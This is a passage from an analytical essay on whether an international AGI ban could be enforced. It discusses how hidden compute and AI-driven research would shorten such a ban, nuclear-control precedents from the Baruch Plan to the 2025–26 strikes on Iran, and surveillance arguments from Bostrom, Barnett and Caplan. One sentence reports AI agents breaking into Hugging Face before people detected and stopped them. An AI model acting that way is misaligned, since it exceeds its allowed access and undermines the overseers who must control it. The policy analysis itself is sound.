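The evidence has serious gaps, however. The largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI's newsletter argues against extending the results across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data, which accounts for much of recent progress, according to the newsletter. And a violator would be working well above 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, because the 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored perform that many operations in about a second. At those larger scales, a violator would already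 get most of the benefit of known methods, so the cap would mainly make new ones harder to discover.

Governments could also tighten the limits as methods improve. The treaty allows this, and Carlsmith suggests planning for it from the start. But lowering a limit is much easier than finding the smaller machines it then covers. Scher and colleagues assume that compute needs fall threefold a year, and calculate that the size at which clusters must be monitored would have to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below two after two years and below one after three. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and say that doing so would be wrong in any case.

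The strongest reply is that chip production is concentrated. The formula holds the violator's compute constant, but a violator who could double its chips every year would cut the 4.4 years to 2.7. A ban that controls the few factories able to make advanced chips can prevent that, and it also stops violators from benefiting from cheaper hardware. Old chips also wear out, and if a hidden stock lost half its capacity every three years, the 4.4 years would become 5.7. This gain is useful but small, because methods improve much faster than chips wear out.

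### If AI does the research

All these replies would be weaker if AI systems took over the research. Carlsmith warns that automation could push algorithmic progress above its historical rate, and the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic suggests this has begun. If compute needs halved every four months, a violator with 1% of the compute would catch up in 2.2 years.

Progress could also accelerate itself, since better AI researchers would find better methods for building even better AI researchers. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, this acceleration continues if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, and otherwise dies out. Existing estimates fall both above and below that threshold. The author leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold progress back, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to a gain of around 100,000-fold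 in one year. At that rate, a violator with 1% of the compute would catch up in about five months.

A hidden project would probably do worse than that. It would have to run its AI researchers and all their experiments on the few chips it had managed to hide, whereas the newsletter is about an industry with enormous data centres. But the treaty would leave existing models available to it, and the better they are at research when the ban begins, the more they would help. This is another reason a ban imposed late would probably be shorter.

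### A few years or several decades?

Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems "at least for a few years, and potentially for decently longer", mainly by controlling compute. He considers those years the most valuable for alignment research anyway. His view fits well with the 2024 estimate. On Scher's faster estimate, a violator with 1% of the compute would need only 18 months to reach the halted frontier, so the ban would hold for a few years only if the hidden stock of compute were smaller, research were slower, or the frontier were still some way from dangerous systems.

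He is much more doubtful about several decades. Many actors could eventually build AI unsafely, and a change of leadership could take a major power out of the agreement. Above all, governments can't easily verify that a rival has stopped research into algorithms. They might be able to confirm that it has no new data centres, but they could hardly rule out a small secret team improving the methods. If each side expects the other to have such a team, each has a reason to set up its own, even though both would prefer that nobody did. The ban then lasts only until the methods are good enough to build AGI on hidden chips. States that foresee this may cheat early or refuse to sign.

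Permitted research could also shorten the ban. If countries want to approve new systems once they are safe, inspectors have to examine how those systems work. Carlsmith points out that a state with a secret project could pass what its inspectors learn to its own developers. Keeping this information from inspectors would avoid such leaks but make it harder for countries to agree that the ban can end.

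This is why Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades, would restrict research as well as chips. For the treaty to hold for 20 years against a violator with 1% of the compute, *g* would have to fall from 2.8 to about 1.26, so that compute needs halved only once every three years. Even that would not protect against a sudden breakthrough. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

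So a ban lasting a few years could rely mostly on controlling chips, while one lasting decades would also have to hold back ideas almost everywhere. The length of the ban also affects what it could achieve. Carlsmith hopes to use the time for alignment research done largely by AI, which might make progress within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use it to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves, but Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

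## What does nuclear control show about enforcing restraint?

A ban on AGI that lasted for decades would need an organization with power over hardware and research almost everywhere. Governments seriously discussed something that ambitious in 1946, when the United States proposed that one international authority should own every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The plan failed, and the much looser system that replaced it has relied on inspections, trade controls, alliances and, several times, bombing.

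### An owner rather than an inspector

The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led its consultants. They started with the idea that countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explains why they gave up this idea.

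Producing nuclear power and producing a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage of a legal industry. A single large uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them. They would also have to track scientists and probably students, and they would have little chance of finding a secret factory that used a method they didn't know about. The job would be too dreary to attract talented people. The report also argues that a country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

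The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. It would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. Countries could still operate safer reactors under licence. Inspection would be far simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The scheme depended on bombs needing uranium, and the consultants conceded that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

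A chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes spreading the Authority's plants among nations, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would still have theirs. The Authority was not expected to defend its plants against the host country. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The chapter also says the Authority should take over no more than security required, because too much centralisation "might make the price of security seem too high".

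### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States in the negotiations. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added penalties. His speech to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences: having or using a bomb illegally, having or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of the ones it had until the system of control was working.

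Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may have mattered less than both sides supposed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the only real sanction against a great power was war, which a veto could neither start nor prevent. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything, which makes it easier to sign but harder to enforce.

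Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

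### Why the Soviet Union refused

Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably never meant to stop it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, finds that both men followed the talks closely but mainly wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one.

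The plan's terms were also bad for the Soviet Union. It began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left American bombs until last, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium reserves, and that the plan required them to reveal both at the start. Inspectors would also have found the sites that a preventive attack would need to hit. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so Soviet officials expected the United States to control the Authority in practice.

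Few powerful Americans were committed to the plan either. Many expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, and one war plan assumed it would last until 1956, although two senior government scientists had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for show. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and advised Washington to recapture "moral ascendancy". OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the talks "a debate in name only".

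Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan faced several independent obstacles, so better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. The deepest was a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans that there was no secret bomb would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it remarkable that the idea got as far as it did. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, had officially offered to give them up, with the support of some people who distrusted international bodies. That support was fragile, and much of it vanished once the Soviets refused the first offer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case, and think the mechanisms behind it are more informative.

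### The bargain that came instead

The idea of owning the world's uranium was abandoned in the 1950s, after prospectors found so much more of it than expected that nobody could control every mine. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker version of Baruch's Authority, followed in 1957. It inspects nuclear plants but owns none of the dangerous ones.

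The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, agreed to inspections and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Almost every country has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

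IAEA safeguards work like an audit. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure. Seals and cameras show whether anything has moved between visits. The agency aims to notice the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone can turn it into a weapon. It sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities. That is about 40 people at work on an average day, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal report expected one enrichment plant to need 300.

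The arrangement had a weakness, because civilian help can also help a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and those restrictions have probably slowed other programmes as much as inspections have.

### What inspectors missed and what they caught

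Iraq showed that an audit of declared material can miss an entire weapons programme. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its main nuclear research centre in the 1980s found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it had been trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some at that same research centre. One of its methods used large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this technique after the Second World War as too inefficient, and few people outside Iraq were looking for it, much as Oppenheimer's group had feared.

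In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries now apply. These countries declare more of their nuclear activity, from uranium mining to the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared sites at short notice and take swabs, because enrichment leaves microscopic traces that are very hard to clean up. But the protocol is voluntary, and the countries that cause the most concern can refuse it or stop applying it.

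Inspectors caught North Korea hiding plutonium work, but other governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. Soon after the inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to open two suspect sites and threatened to leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Instead, a deal in 1994 froze plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following January. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens. Other governments knew roughly what was happening throughout, but none was willing to fight a war to stop it.

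South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. South Africa dismantled them in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. The IAEA then compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. But nobody forced South Africa to disarm. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the government had lost its reasons for wanting a bomb. White rule was also about to end, and the government perhaps did not want its successors to inherit one.

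### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were about seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries could probably build a bomb within a few years of deciding to.

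Kennedy's figures are an imperfect test of the treaty, because he was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful" and wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests. Many countries had also lost interest for their own reasons. Maas found that governments have abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, often because of cost or politics. Others stopped because an ally insisted. The United States was able to press South Korea to give up its programme in the 1970s, and Taiwan in the 1980s, because both depended on American protection. No country has similar leverage over the two that lead in AI.

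Still, the combination of treaty, alliances and trade controls worked far better than most people expected in 1963, without a single world authority. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. That is a fair reading of the nuclear record, but partial enforcement also lets some violators through. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested their first bombs after the treaty took effect. The world has survived those failures so far, but many advocates of an AGI ban do not think it could survive even one violation of that ban.

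### Bombs and sabotage

People proposed using force against a nuclear programme before there was a treaty to enforce. During the American nuclear monopoly, several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who expected a far worse war later, also favoured this on at least one occasion. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked. The public was tired of war, the military didn't know where the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. At the end of 1947, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs.

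Later attacks have been on weaker countries, with mixed results.

| Target | Delay | Effect on the programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981** | Probably years for plutonium | Hardened it: Iraq turned to secret enrichment |
| **Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007** | Apparently permanent | No known attempt to rebuild |
| **Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, by the Stuxnet worm, around 2009–10** | Months to perhaps two years | Iran replaced the machines and added more |
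| **Several sites in Iran, 2025 and 2026** | Substantial, but of unknown length | Inspectors lost access, and Iran's intentions are unclear |

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it had begun to operate. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium in secret, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it, so the raid may have done less to keep Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb than its admirers say. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined covert one. That programme ended only after the 1991 war and years of intrusive inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed that the programme had restarted. The programme had not restarted, and the IAEA had told the Security Council shortly before the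 invasion that it had found no evidence of a revival.

Syria's case suggests that attacking a nuclear programme does not always make a state pursue it harder. Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had never declared, and Syria removed the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor. Syria had depended on North Korean help for the project and was soon fighting a civil war, so it was less able to start again than Iraq had been.

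Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them quickly and kept producing more enriched uranium. Days after further sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far closer to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb than anything it had produced before. The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more for a while. Under it, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, kept enrichment below 3.67% and accepted close monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

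The latest attacks have been much bigger. On 13 June 2025 Israel began 12 days of strikes on Iran, and the United States joined in by attacking Iran's main enrichment sites. Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the strikes began, but it has not been able to find or measure that stockpile since. The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) gives an estimate that Iran has enough for up to ten weapons if it decides to make them.

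The timing of the bombing also kept inspectors from seeing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Israel hit nuclear sites again. In June Grossi, the head of the IAEA, cited a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents had signed as proof that his inspectors would return. By mid-November they had returned to the Bushehr power station but to none of the enrichment sites. The IAEA's board had meanwhile referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges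 Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

The strikes have almost certainly delayed the programme. Both Iran and the IAEA said in June 2026 that enrichment had stopped, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that in October Grossi saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. It is unknown whether the strikes have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that being unable to check the uranium is not evidence that anyone has diverted it. But the attackers gave up their most reliable information about the programme. Iran says it won't admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Soviet officials had a similar worry in 1946, and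 governments are less likely to admit inspectors if they expect airstrikes to follow.

### What control cost in liberty

The United States restricted nuclear ideas much more severely than the treaty later required. Its 1946 secrecy law covers even ideas that a private citizen works out alone, and it originally allowed the death penalty for passing on nuclear secrets with intent to injure the country. To get the security clearance they needed for the work, scientists had to let investigators examine their friends and political views. Officials could also use clearances against people who disagreed with them. Oppenheimer opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and losing his clearance in 1954 ended his influence over nuclear policy.

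The law's hardest test came in 1979, when The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist without scientific training, had worked out the design from published material and interviews. The government persuaded a federal judge to forbid publication, but dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine then published the article.

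Secrecy was also hard to manage. In August 1945 the US government published its own account of the bomb project, and Soviet officials had 30,000 copies printed in translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors, and the general in charge had the mention removed from the second. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the omission. An official list of prohibited AI research might similarly show violators which ideas the experts thought most promising.

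These harms were real, but they fell mainly on people who worked with nuclear technology or wrote about it. Much of the secrecy existed to protect America's own arsenal, and would have been less necessary if the country had given up its weapons. The system for stopping other countries from building nuclear weapons hardly affects ordinary people. IAEA inspectors examine uranium and plutonium, and have no reason to search homes or read private messages.

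Nuclear control could stay this narrow because a bomb requires kilograms of material that does not occur in nature in usable form. Producing it takes an industrial plant, specialised equipment and usually a government's money. Historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, says that "no amount of knowledge" could make a bomb without raw uranium. Millions of people could therefore learn how a bomb works without becoming dangerous. The Acheson-Lilienthal group expected that inspectors would have to keep track of scientists and students. Inspectors haven't had to, mainly because governments accepted a less reliable system than the group wanted, one that only makes a bomb slow and risky to build.

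### How well does the comparison fit AGI?

#### Scarce material and copyable software

Nuclear control is manageable because enriched uranium has to come out of a plant, a few kilograms at a time. Software is harder to control because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and anyone can then copy them again. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because they too come from a few expensive factories. But the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and has not changed much since the 1940s, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by more than half every year.

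Nuclear technology did make some progress of this kind. The first enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world, and modern centrifuges can produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in a building the size of a supermarket. Inspectors adapted by looking for centrifuge parts and taking swabs. But enrichment took decades to become that compact. The AI treaty's designers think they might have only two or three years before dangerous clusters shrink to one or two chips.

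#### Visibility

A big data centre is about as easy to find as an enrichment plant, but its purpose is harder to establish. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring in a laboratory how far the uranium is enriched. They have no equivalent test yet for whether a row of chips is training a forbidden model. Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir argues that nuclear arms control is the right model for agreeing red lines and crisis channels but the wrong one for enforcing them. He points out that China was making advanced chips for Huawei phones within a year of tighter American controls. This example shows that export restrictions do not fully hold against a target determined to evade them, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty that China itself had signed, with inspectors in its factories.

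#### Commercial value

In the 1940s governments owned the nuclear industry, and nobody knew whether it would ever make money, whereas private companies lead AI development and already earn billions from it. This difference matters because the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries civilian technology in return for restraint. A similar offer for AI would give members access to useful but limited systems, such as the tool AI that Aguirre favours.

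Such an offer would work only if a stable line separated the useful technology from the dangerous one. The Acheson-Lilienthal group thought they had found one for uranium. They planned to give countries "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but denaturing proved technically impossible. Nuclear control survived because making a weapon from civilian material still took time and a large plant. Turning a tool AI into something more general and autonomous might take much less time and much smaller facilities.

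#### Danger to the builder

AGI should be easier to renounce than nuclear weapons in one respect. If Grace is right that superintelligence would probably destroy its builder, a government convinced of this would need less coercion to keep to a ban. North Korea had no such reason to stop building nuclear weapons, which mainly threaten other countries and may well make their owner safer.

But a government first has to be convinced of the danger. By 1946 people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are subtle and more theoretical. They add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A leader who doubts the danger would therefore have more reason to race for AGI than Stalin had to race for the bomb.

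#### The powers that kept their weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognised nuclear powers to give up their arsenals, and they still have them more than half a century later. Many other members could go without nuclear weapons because the United States or the Soviet Union had promised to defend them with its own. A similar AGI treaty would let the leading countries build AGI and forbid it to the rest. That might limit how many countries had it, but it would not prevent loss of control in the countries that built it. A real ban would have to bind the leading countries too, so its closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan.

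Two differences favour the ban. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the talks of 1946 might have gone better if the United States and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal in power, because a bargain with matching sacrifices would have been easier to find. American AI companies lead Chinese ones by perhaps a year at most, a much smaller gap than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The second difference is that no country has AGI yet, so neither side would have to hand over a working weapon and trust the other to follow. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. They might resist less while they have no AGI to surrender, but once one country has it, its rivals would be negotiating without it, as Stalin did without the bomb.

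## Would enforcement require mass surveillance or a police state?

Nuclear inspectors don't need to search homes, because nobody can make an atomic bomb in one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in the 1930s that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and soon any bright science student can work out the method. Governments ban glass and batteries but can't collect them all. In the optimistic version, many cities burn, and the survivors live without electricity under police raids, paid informers and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

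Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

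- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things on their territory.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

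### Which kind of danger is AGI?

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. He lists AI among the technologies that might one day create a Type-2a danger, and in a note he puts a race to superintelligence under the same type. The other entries in the last column are extrapolations from his definitions.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | How AGI might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-0** | Everyone accepts a technology that turns out to be deadly | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Governments and developers wrongly agree that a system is safe |
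| **Type-1** | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Training becomes cheap enough for small groups |
| **Type-2a** | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear rivals who gain by striking first | Companies or states race and neglect safety |
| **Type-2b** | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up | A much worse form of global warming | Firms everywhere each hand a little more control to AI |

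The types need different remedies. Against Type-2a, Bostrom recommends a strong ability to settle matters between states. He doubts that watching citizens would help, and thinks it might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at controlling their own people. Mass surveillance is the remedy for Type-1, because governments would have to catch every dangerous person before he acted. The hypothesis therefore supports a treaty while only a few companies in a few countries can train frontier models, and would support cameras in homes only if AGI became cheap enough for small groups to build.

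AGI would also differ from the easy bomb in who might cause a disaster. The danger from the bomb comes from the very few people who want mass destruction, while someone could build an uncontrollable AI just by being overconfident, which is far more common. But the threat of prison deters people who hope to get rich much better than it deters people who are willing to die.

### The freedom tag

To show what very thorough policing might look like, Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and flags anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the device off only where other sensors can see them. He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, governments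 could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, and he thinks savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

He calls the device a "freedom tag" and says in a note that the Orwellian name is deliberate. He doesn't recommend building it. He explicitly gives no verdict on whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the harms, some of which he names. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could impose their views on everyone else, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour of such powers, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

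Critics sometimes overstate Bostrom's proposal. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against his vulnerable world hypothesis, treats the proposal as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that Bostrom offers no such thing and discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. The reader is right about what Bostrom wrote, but Bostrom also says he will set aside most objections because they are already well known. His paper therefore develops the case for surveillance in detail and gives the case against it a few paragraphs.

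Timing is a harder problem, because a system like this would take many years to build, while a black ball might give only days or hours of warning. Governments might therefore want to build it early and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse it. Bostrom answers that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies must agree before it reveals anything, and that building a careful system in calm times might keep governments from building a brutal one in a panic. Both answers are reasonable, but nobody has tried either on anything like this scale, and he leaves open how well they would work.

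### From easy bombs to cheap AGI

In *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett applies similar reasoning to AI. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lasting ban has to hold in every country. One that stayed outside could build AGI and might, within a decade, become richer than the rest of the world combined.
2. Training AGI will eventually be cheap, because chips and methods both keep improving.
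3. Better methods are ideas. Small teams find many of them and publish them online, so stopping them means suppressing what people ordinarily consider free speech.
4. Enforcement has to be stronger than the temptation to break the ban, and the temptation is enormous.
5. So it is plausible that only a global police state could keep a ban going for more than a few decades.

Barnett supports the first premise with the example of tax havens. Most governments would gain if all of them taxed capital at a decent rate, and they have tried several times to agree to do so. Havens survive because each one profits from staying out, and he expects the profit from AGI to be far larger.

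He says the conclusion is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he doesn't accuse people who want a pause of wanting a police state. He agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence for a catastrophe was strong enough. One reason was that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality and act on it about as well as an ordinary adult. That reason looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though a break-in that people detected and stopped is far from permanent loss of control.

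Barnett also expects the harm to outlast the ban. He cites East Germans, who still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification and are more likely to support socialist politicians. This is decent evidence that a regime can have a lasting effect on political culture, but voting for the left is not a harm, so it is poor evidence of lasting damage.

Some opponents of a pause go further than he does and argue that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. They count such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. Their argument depends heavily on the tyranny being permanent, because people can recover from a police state that falls after 40 years, horrific as it is. Every totalitarian state that has fallen so far did so in less than a century.

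### Why earlier tyrannies ended

"The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, examines whether the next totalitarian regime might last. In highlights on Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years, when it lost the Second World War.

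The cases suggest that these regimes have two main weaknesses. When a dictator dies, his successor may believe less in the cause. Other countries can also defeat the regime, take in its refugees, or lead its officials to doubt the system by being richer and freer.

Thorough surveillance would help a regime with the first weakness, because the regime could identify doubters inside the ruling party before they rose high enough to change course. A world government would remove the second, since there would be no foreign army, nowhere to flee and no example of a better society elsewhere. AI might remove a third check, which is that soldiers and police can refuse to shoot. Bostrom mentions in a note that a centralised AI police force could put down any resistance, so that a ruler would no longer depend on anyone's loyalty.

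In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He adds that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for a greater one. In his chapter, he lowers the probability to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

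Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, and nobody could test them. Still, the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows that he sees the danger mostly in the disappearance of rival states, and much less in strict laws. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would remain rival states with their own armies and intelligence services, and each could veto the other's proposals. This is far from a single government, but both countries would gain new reasons and legal cover for watching their own scientists.

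*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is similarly cautious. It says that no totalitarian state has come close to lasting control of the world, but that advanced AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare might soon make such control possible. It still considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes. An AGI ban would keep the most advanced AI from dictators as well as from everyone else, which complicates the case against a ban.

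### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are both strong and each restrains the other. They call a state that dominates society a "despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to govern an "absent" Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) goes through their examples. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 left the corridor on the despotic side, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has never had a state strong enough to enter it, and Britain and the United States are inside.

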